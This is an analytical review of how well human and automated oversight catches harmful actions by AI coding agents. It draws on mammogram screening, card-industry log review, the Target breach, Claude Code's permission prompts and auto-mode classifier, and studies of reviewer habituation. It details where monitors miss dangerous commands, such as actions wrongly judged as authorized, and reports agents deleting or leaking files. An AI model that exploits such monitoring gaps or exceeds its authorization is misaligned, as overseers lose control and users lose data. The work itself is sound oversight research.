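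| Audited performance | Comparison with peers, a yearly test and monthly reviews of interval cancers | None |

A company might assign trained staff to its agents' logs, but it would still have trouble learning whether they had judged the logs correctly. In breast screening, further tests after a recall usually settle whether the woman has cancer. If a reader wrongly clears a woman, her cancer will often cause symptoms, and the cancer registry can report it to the screening center. But when the shop owner passes the line about the old export files, no problem appears until the tax office asks for the invoices. Even then, the owner may not remember the digest or realize it contained a warning.

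The English trial didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them kept detection steady. Setting their own pace may have helped readers as much as their training did. *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary by NIHR Evidence, limits the finding to programs in which two people read each mammogram separately. Such programs are rare in the United States. A company with one log reviewer therefore can't cite the trial as evidence that its reviewer will stay alert.

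Some of the conditions would be easy to copy. A second person could read part of the digest without seeing the first person's decisions, and the two could discuss every disagreement. When a problem was discovered later, the company could find the log line that recorded it and check who had passed it. This would roughly correspond to the monthly reviews of interval cancers. It would miss problems that were never discovered, but it would give reviewers real examples of lines that had looked harmless.

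Evans and colleagues suggest that clinics could also routinely use planted cases to audit their readers. This has an advantage over a yearly test, because readers can behave differently when they know they are being tested. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' performance in experiments does not reliably match their performance in the clinic.

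## Daily security-log review in the card-payment industry

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which has long required them to review their computer logs every day. The logs record events such as logins, changes to user accounts and access to card data, nearly all of them legitimate. This daily review is the closest precedent for asking someone to check an agent's action log each morning. The body that writes the standard came to think that people could not do the review by reading the logs themselves, and since 2025 it has required companies to use software.

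### From daily reading to automated review

*A Quick Tech Tutorial* (2013), by the hosting company Otava, quotes the older wording: "Review logs for all system components at least daily." Version 3 of the standard, released that November, required daily review only of security events and the logs of the most important systems, such as firewalls and systems that store card data. Companies could decide how often to review the rest.

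Companies disagreed about what the rule meant, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Effective Daily Log Monitoring* (2016). Some took "daily" to mean every business day, while the Council meant every 24 hours. Many took "review" to mean that a person had to read the log, although the standard already allowed software to do it. Even companies with mature security programs struggled to keep up, and many decided that monitoring logs cost more than it was worth. The Council doubted that having people watch log data scroll across a screen had ever been feasible.

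Some reviewers already investigated only the exceptions. *Complete PCI DSS Log Review Procedures* (Chuvakin, 2010) describes a simple way to do this. If a system produces the same seven types of message every day and an eighth appears, the reviewer investigates the eighth. If it is harmless, the reviewer can add it to the baseline, the list of normal messages. Chuvakin calls the method extremely effective with many kinds of log. But it would miss the lost invoices if the shop's agent regularly deleted folders, because one more deletion would not be a new type of message. The Council therefore recommends looking at context as well. For example, a database administrator's login is ordinary unless it follows five failed attempts.

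Version 4, released in 2022, changed automated log review from an option to a requirement, though it remained only a recommendation until 31 March 2025. The current text, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), explains: "Manual log reviews are difficult to perform, even for one or two systems." Companies must still review logs daily and deal with any anomalies they find. But a company can now truthfully report that it reviews its critical logs every day even if people have looked only at the entries the software selected.

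To check compliance, assessors read the company's procedures, inspect its tools, watch the process and interview staff. The standard's tests for log review don't measure what share of the problems in the logs reviewers catch.

### Compliance and breach discovery

Verizon regularly reports on how well companies comply with the standard. In its figures, full compliance peaked at 55.4% of companies in 2016, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems Report Documents Struggle to Protect Card Data*. Full compliance means meeting all twelve of the standard's main requirements, the tenth of which is logging and monitoring, so at least 55.4% of companies must have met that requirement that year.

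Among companies that had suffered a confirmed breach of card data, only 8.4% had the logging requirement in place at the time, according to eWeek's report on Verizon's 2018 edition. The contrast with 55.4% may overstate how much log review protects companies, because the two groups may have differed in many other ways. A company that neglects its logs probably neglects other defenses too, and investigators who arrive after a breach may judge more strictly than a routine assessor. The requirement also covers storing logs and synchronizing clocks, so a company could fail it while reading its logs every day. Compliance may have changed considerably since then. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) raises the question of how companies should measure whether their controls work, which can't be answered from compliance rates.

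Another approach is to ask who discovers breaches. The security firm Mandiant, part of Google, publishes yearly figures from the intrusions it investigates in all industries. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. Outside organizations told them in 34% of cases, down from 43%. In the other 14%, they heard from the attackers, who want the victim to know in ransomware cases.

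Those figures don't show how often log review finds a breach. The 52% includes every kind of internal detection, from antivirus alerts to an employee noticing something odd, and Mandiant gives no separate figure for logs. Nobody can count the breaches that remain undiscovered, so the 52% also isn't the share of all breaches that internal detection catches.

Mandiant's data also suggest that daily review works badly against some attacks. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which does the serious damage. The median time before that handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Other intruders, who used one stealthy program, stayed for an average of 393 days. The card standard requires companies to keep logs for only 12 months, so by the time a company discovers such an intrusion, it may have deleted the record of how the attackers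 got in.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. The main public account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), written by the committee's majority staff. It gives this sequence:

| Date in 2013 | Event |
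|---|---|
| September | An assessor certifies that Target complies with the card standard |
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behavior on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software to send out stolen data, and Target's intrusion-detection system raises urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update their software, which sets off more alerts, and data starts to leave the network |
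| 12 December | The Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

The alerts on 30 November came two days before any data left Target's network, so a prompt response could have prevented the theft. Target's managers testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them 12 days after the alerts.

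Target's security team in Bangalore saw an alert and passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action, according to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). A rule requiring more frequent reading would not have helped, because the system had produced a record and someone had read it. The staff in Minneapolis either did not recognize the danger or recognized it and failed to act.

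The Senate staff suggest that the team may have taken the alert for a false positive, if the system raised alarms often. The alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", so little set it apart from others. Alarm fatigue is a common explanation for breaches in this industry, and Bartels (2018), in *PCI Requirement 10.6.1*, written for an audit firm, sees "log fatigue" in many of them. It remains a guess for Target, because the Senate staff worked from press reports and outside analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, and they don't say how many other alerts the team was handling.

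Target had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malicious software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most security teams avoid such automatic responses because false alarms are frequent and they fear that responding to one would disrupt the business. False alarms may therefore have contributed to the breach even if nobody at Target was tired of them.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

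Large companies often have a security operations center or pay an outside firm to run one. The center is a team that investigates alerts from all the company's systems. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in such centers and interviewed 21 people at seven of them. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. One interviewee said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

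The 99% figure is one person's estimate, and it combines false alarms with correct alarms that need no action. Other interviewees separated the two, as Bonafide did with hospital alarms. In one example of a false alarm, a customer sold a kind of table whose description contained the words "drop table", which are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm about an attack. Correct alarms about something the company does legitimately or has chosen to tolerate, such as running an outdated version of Java, are called benign triggers. Interviewees thought benign triggers were more common than false alarms, and Alahmadi and colleagues believe they account for most of the 99%.

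Recognizing that an alarm has a harmless cause takes knowledge of the business that the alarm doesn't contain. One team investigated a surge in network traffic and eventually learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another noticed large transfers to an unfamiliar company, which turned out to be a recent acquisition.

Analysts who work for outside customers can also face blame or fines if they miss an attack, so they report doubtful alarms to be safe, and the customer gets another unreliable warning. The interviews can't show how many attacks analysts miss as a result, because Alahmadi and colleagues collected opinions and did not test detection. They also recruited through senior contacts, mostly at security firms in the UK.

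Yang, Iyer and Wang examined 115 million network alerts recorded between 2018 and 2022 by a center that protects supercomputers at the University of Illinois. The center recorded about 79,000 alerts a day, more than any team could read. It had 11 known successful attacks in the same period, or one every four or five months. A single attack can set off many alerts or none, so these figures don't show what share of the alerts were real. Yang (2024) reports, in slides on the study, that understanding an attack afterwards took 53 days on average and usually occupied more than one analyst.

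In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts at a real security operations center often identified true threats correctly but struggled to justify their decisions with accurate evidence. Log reviewers might similarly fail a test that asks them to reconstruct what an agent did, yet still catch most problems. But a correct decision without a sound reason is hard for anyone else to check, and the reviewer's judgment may not hold up when the agent does something new.

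Kersten (2023) describes outsourced centers whose written procedures specify the steps for each type of alert so completely that the first analyst has almost nothing to decide. The records would show that a person handled every alert, even though that person's judgment would have had little effect on the outcome.

### Checking the rules that select the exceptions

Automation changed what people have to check. In the centers that Alahmadi and colleagues studied, analysts write the rules that decide which events raise an alarm, and review past alarms to adjust them. A bad rule makes the software hide every event of a given kind until somebody corrects it, whereas a person who misreads one line of a log misses one event.

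Suppose the shop's software flags deletions, and the owner dismisses several harmless ones in the folder of old exports. The owner then saves time each morning by adding a rule that deletions there need no attention. Some months later, the bookkeeper starts keeping invoices in that folder. The software still applies the rule correctly, so the digest doesn't mention deleted invoices.

The card standard only partly addresses this. Since 31 March 2025, every company has had to detect and respond to failures of its log-review software, such as the program going offline. But software that correctly applies an outdated rule has not obviously failed. The standard's guidance recommends but does not require that companies periodically review their tools' settings. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that some detection rules were written in a hurry to catch new threats and never reviewed because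 nobody had time.

The advice also conflicts on how much to filter out. The Council's 2016 guidance calls alerts about unimportant events "just noisemakers" and recommends alerts only for events that need a response. Mandiant warns that attacks now often begin with a minor infection, and tells security teams to give routine malware alerts high priority. Both can be right, but a company that removed alerts because they had been harmless so far could remove the ones Mandiant wants prioritized. As with hospital alarms, a drop in the number of alerts doesn't show that people respond better to those that remain.

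Two kinds of planted test could help check whether log review works. The Council suggests generating a fake event every one to five minutes to confirm that the detection software still works. The software would have to keep these 288 to 1,440 daily events away from the analysts, so the test wouldn't show whether a person would notice a real one. The standard also requires companies to hire or assign someone to try to break into their systems at least once a year. If the analysts don't know when this will happen, it tests everything from the log entry to the response. One exercise a year can reveal a serious gap, but it is far too few to estimate how often a company would detect a real attack.

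A random sample of the lines that the software filtered out will usually miss a rare problem. If one line in 5,000 is bad, a sample of 200 has about a 96% chance of containing no bad lines. The owner would probably learn more by reviewing the filter rules every few months and checking whether the reason for each still holds. A list of 15 rules is short enough to read properly, and reading a rule that ignores deletions in a particular folder would prompt the owner to check what the folder now contains. This review is still repetitive and will usually find nothing wrong, and Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how reliably analysts do it.

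## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

The payment industry kept its daily log review but had software do most of the reading. In 2026 Anthropic made a similar change to the approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, after finding that users approved nearly all of them. It also published usage data and a controlled test of whether people would refuse a dangerous command.

### From prompts to auto mode

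Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The prompt showed the command itself, so if the shop's agent worked this way, the owner would see something like "rm -r exports/old". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that technical users can judge such a prompt, but other people typically can't.

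Users who tired of the prompts could write a rule that always allowed certain commands, click "don't ask again", or switch to a mode that skipped the prompts. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched on 24 March 2026, gives the decision to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each action. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. OpenAI added a similar option to its coding agent, Codex, in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex sessions in that mode stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

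Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system decides which actions to allow. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead at once, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

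The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

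False alarms therefore do less harm here than on a hospital ward. If one action in 5,000 is dangerous, a classifier that blocks 0.4% of harmless actions makes about 20 false blocks for every dangerous action. Most of these blocks only make the agent try again, and nobody has to read them.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting a task. Anthropic infers that many users approve individual commands by reflex.

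That may be true, but the approval rate can't show it. With *p* for the prevalence of dangerous commands, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the share of prompts that a user refuses is:

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous command and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of prompts. A user who refuses only one in ten dangerous commands and 3% of the harmless ones also approves 97%. When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how often users approve harmless ones.

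The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because some users moved to auto mode between March and August, which may have changed the mix of people answering prompts.

The plan figure shows that users do object when they have a reason to. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans contained anything harmful. People who ask for a plan have probably decided to read it. The 36-point gap therefore reflects differences in what users are asked to approve as well as in how much attention they give it.

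Users' settings are better evidence that many had stopped reviewing commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. At some time, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

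A user who approves a prompt may have read it, but a user who sets a broad rule approves commands that nobody has seen yet. Such a rule can still be sensible if the agent works on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Anthropic's figures don't separate rules on such machines from rules on computers that hold people's real work.

Programmers describe themselves as selective. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests:

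| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check writing, deleting and requests for greater privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If the last row of the table describes what people actually do, they should catch most dangerous commands even though they approve nearly everything else.

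### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

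The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Both must therefore have caught 137, and 110 got past both:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
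| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had stopped every command that either the person or the classifier flagged, it would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone, or one extra command for every 175 dangerous ones. If one command in 5,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer roughly 880,000 prompts to catch one command that the classifier missed.

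People are most useful as a second check when they catch what the first one misses. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. The commands that got past the classifier may have been less obviously dangerous.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This resembles habituation to security warnings, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. If it didn't, the late group may have contained more people who clicked through prompts quickly or whose tasks produced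 more prompts.

Even the early group approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If all testers had done as well, they would have caught 17% instead of 13.6%, so repetition within the session explains only a small part of the misses. Some testers may have learned to click through prompts before the study began. Others may not have understood the command or may have seen no reason to care about it.

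The results also lack a false-alarm rate, which is how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity (*d′*) would have fallen from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, and they would have almost stopped telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. But if their refusals of harmless commands fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.9, and they would only have become less willing to refuse commands (a stricter criterion). Anthropic could show which happened by publishing how often the testers refused the ordinary prompts.

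### How far the 13.6% and the 89% apply

The testers were paid to finish a coding task and had none of their own files in the test environment, so they had less reason to study a deletion command than someone whose own work is on the disk. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own projects.

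In two smaller experiments, people refused a much larger share of the bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the task. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action refused about 60% of those seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, volunteers refused 45% of the bad requests.

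Prevalence was 39% in the first experiment and 50% in the second, while each of Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. The prevalence effect would produce a difference in this direction, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the actions, people and prompts also differed.

There are also reasons to doubt the classifier's 89%. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, and it doesn't say how many different commands the study used or who chose them. A command swapped into an unrelated task is also easy for a classifier to catch, because it has nothing to do with what the user asked for. Agents' real mistakes usually look like attempts to do the task. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere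 from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorized. For example, asking an agent to clean up proposed code changes doesn't necessarily authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

An independent test points to the same weakness. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents maintenance tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The requests often left out a restriction, such as deleting only the user's own files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorized, and blocked 19 of the 52 that didn't. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions with the restriction written into the request, the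 classifier approved only 8% of those that
exceeded it. The sample is small and the results varied. On repeated runs with the original requests, the classifier approved between 10 and 16 of the 24.

A user working on their own project often knows the missing restriction. The shop owner knows, or could find out, that the bookkeeper keeps invoices in the old exports folder, while the classifier has only the request to clear it out. Anthropic's testers had no such knowledge of their files, so the study removed the main advantage a real user has over the classifier. The study is fair evidence about commands that anyone should recognize as dangerous, but much weaker evidence about commands that are dangerous only because of what a particular folder contains.

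Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison also wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its study measured testers clicking through routine work, so it can't show how much people would catch if they set aside time to check one important change.

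### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate of harm was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

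Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose they flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions would be flagged and involve serious harm, compared with 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions behind either percentage.

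Users also chose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each step by hand. If many people do the same, the manual sessions included more of the work that could go badly wrong. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. Randomly assigning users to one mode or the other for a month would avoid most of these problems.

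### From approving to interrupting

A user who stops approving each step can still watch the agent and stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates auto mode, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

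Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit less reassuring ones. Users who approve every command can refuse one they dislike, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each command, they have to interrupt to make the same objection. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who were dissatisfied with the agent may have left long before their 750th session, in which case some of the difference between new and experienced users comes from who stayed rather than from how people changed with experience.

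A rising interruption rate is good evidence that people are paying some attention to the agent's work, but poor evidence that they would catch a harmful command. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

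The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The data don't show whether this is because most turns were fine or because nobody was watching. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long.

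Interrupting also works only if the user is there and the harm takes time. The shop's agent deleted the folder at 02:05, in a single step, while the owner was asleep. Most actions are more forgiving. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, and with the others a user who notices late can often still repair the damage. (Developers get a further chance to catch mistakes when they review the finished code.)

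### Reports of lost files

Accidents show where user approval has failed outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Harm was confirmed in 158 of the reports. The reports covered 13 products, and 97 were about Claude Code.

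Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do, so at least six involved both. The model's own errors contributed to more reports (168), as did failures of the surrounding software (218).

These counts can't show how often any of this happens. People post about dramatic losses, but not about the thousands of commands that went well or damage they never noticed. The reports suggest that Anthropic's experiment covered only part of the problem. All of its testers saw the dangerous command, but most of the users who contributed to these accidents had turned the prompts off.

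The 31 cases with uninformative prompts are a different failure, which closer attention might not have prevented. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything in the script. Zhong and colleagues therefore propose a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user has seen their effect. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still held for the user to accept or reject. The researchers didn't test how well users would make that decision.

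Hossain and colleagues did test whether better information helps people. They divided their 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
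| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a report. The recipient and file name looked right, and only the earlier steps showed that the agent had built the report from the full invoices.

Volunteers with more information refused more harmless requests as well as more bad ones, but they were also better at telling the two apart. *d′*, a measure of that ability calculated here from the pooled rates, rises from 1.3 with the short description to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the rearranged facts. Most of the gain came from showing more facts, first the exact details of the action and then the instructions and the log. The further gain from rearranging them could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference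 in bad approvals runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more.

The better prompts took about twice as long to answer. A developer who gets 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on the short descriptions and 55 minutes on the rearranged ones. Few people would accept the extra time for every command, but it would be reasonable for the two or three a day that could destroy something.

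## Reviewing agents' code over seven months

Anthropic's study covered only one session for each of its 1,053 testers, so it can't show whether a person becomes less careful over months. Showing that requires a record of the same person's decisions over a long period, which public software projects keep.

A programmer or an agent usually proposes a change to a project's code by submitting a pull request, which shows the change. Someone with the authority to merge it into the project then does so or turns it down. Reviewers can approve the change, request corrections or just comment, either on the whole change or on particular lines. Public projects on GitHub display all of this with names and times, so anyone can follow the same reviewer from one change to the next.

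A pull request, like an approval prompt, normally takes effect only after a person agrees. But the reviewer can see the whole change and spend days reviewing it.

### The same 400 reviewers, early and late

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews that 400 people wrote over about seven months of 2025. The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. Each person had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. The paper compares the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. It also sorts all the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time and divides them into tenths.

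| Measure | Early | Late | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

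Most reviews only comment, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. Among reviews that approved or requested corrections, approvals rose from 71% in the first tenth to 88% in the last.

The 14.5-point rise between the first and last tenths may exaggerate how much individuals changed. If the researchers grouped reviews by number, with everyone's third review together and everyone's fourth together, only the most active reviewers would appear in the last tenth, and they may have approved more readily from the start. The 6.7-point rise between the two halves is a more reliable measure of individual change because every reviewer contributes to both.

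From the first half to the second, approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for 20%. The median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, or eight or nine per half, so one different decision would shift that person's approval rate for a half by 11 or 12 points. Chance alone would make many reviewers look stricter or more lenient, but in roughly equal numbers. Rises outnumbered falls by too much to be chance, although the data can't show which reviewers had really become more lenient.

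### What the controls exclude

Coding agents improved during 2025, so approval might have risen with the date rather than with reviewers' experience. To check this, Yu and colleagues modeled each of 343 reviewers' decisions separately, using the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Approval increased with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for 46%. This is evidence against a cause that affected everyone at once, such as a new model release.

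However, each person's experience grows as time passes, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the effects of experience and date well. An agent's code changes may also get better the longer a project uses it, because people learn which tasks to give it and write standing instructions for it.

The median size of the changes stayed almost the same, so a drop in the number of lines to read does not explain why reviewers approved more. A 50-line change can still be simpler or better than an earlier one of the same length.

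Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

But this would also happen if the agents' code improved. Or agents may have taken over the routine changes and left people with the harder ones, which would lower approval of human-written code even if reviewers kept the same standards. The comparison was also between whole groups, month by month, because only 26 reviewers had enough data for a paired comparison.

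Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by between 8.7 and 9.8 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, so an improvement in one product can't explain the trend. The trend could still reflect improvements in all of them, since every agent in this analysis received updates that year.

Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, which is the study's main gap. If fewer of the later changes had faults, reviewers were right to approve more of them. The researchers acknowledge this but favor habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more changes but inspect the code just as thoroughly.

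That argument is weak. Reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would draw fewer comments from an equally careful reader. An approval also usually needs less explanation than a request for corrections, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose, even if people read just as closely. And people may reasonably read less when their trust is justified.

The time to review also doesn't show how closely reviewers read the code, because it starts when the agent submits a change and includes nights, weekends and time in a queue. A reviewer might open a change after 13 hours and then approve it in 20 seconds or spend an hour on it. Yu and colleagues suspect that queues grew longer and reading time got shorter, but they measured only the total. Habituation, workload and justified trust could each explain what they found.

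### Do people review agents' code less than other people's?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests from the same dataset. A person took part in reviewing 16%, and AI tools alone reviewed the rest. Projects differ in how they use reviews, so these figures don't necessarily show neglect. In projects that received changes from both agents and people, a person reviewed 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's.

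The content of the reviews differed more. In those projects, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's changes. Someone may write such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after only glancing at a red warning, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how many people evaluated the code.

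A missing review is just as ambiguous, because a project's owner can merge a change without leaving a review, whether or not they read it. Yu and colleagues' data would leave out people who did this, so the study would understate the decline if some reviewers stopped reviewing altogether.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This is evidence against simple rubber-stamping, because people who approved code without looking would have had little to discuss. But the extra rounds could mean that the code was worse, and an average can't show whether the discussion shrank over time.

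The closest thing to a replication covers a longer period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared open-source AI projects from 224 organizations in early 2024 with the same projects between late 2025 and mid-2026. People kept reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

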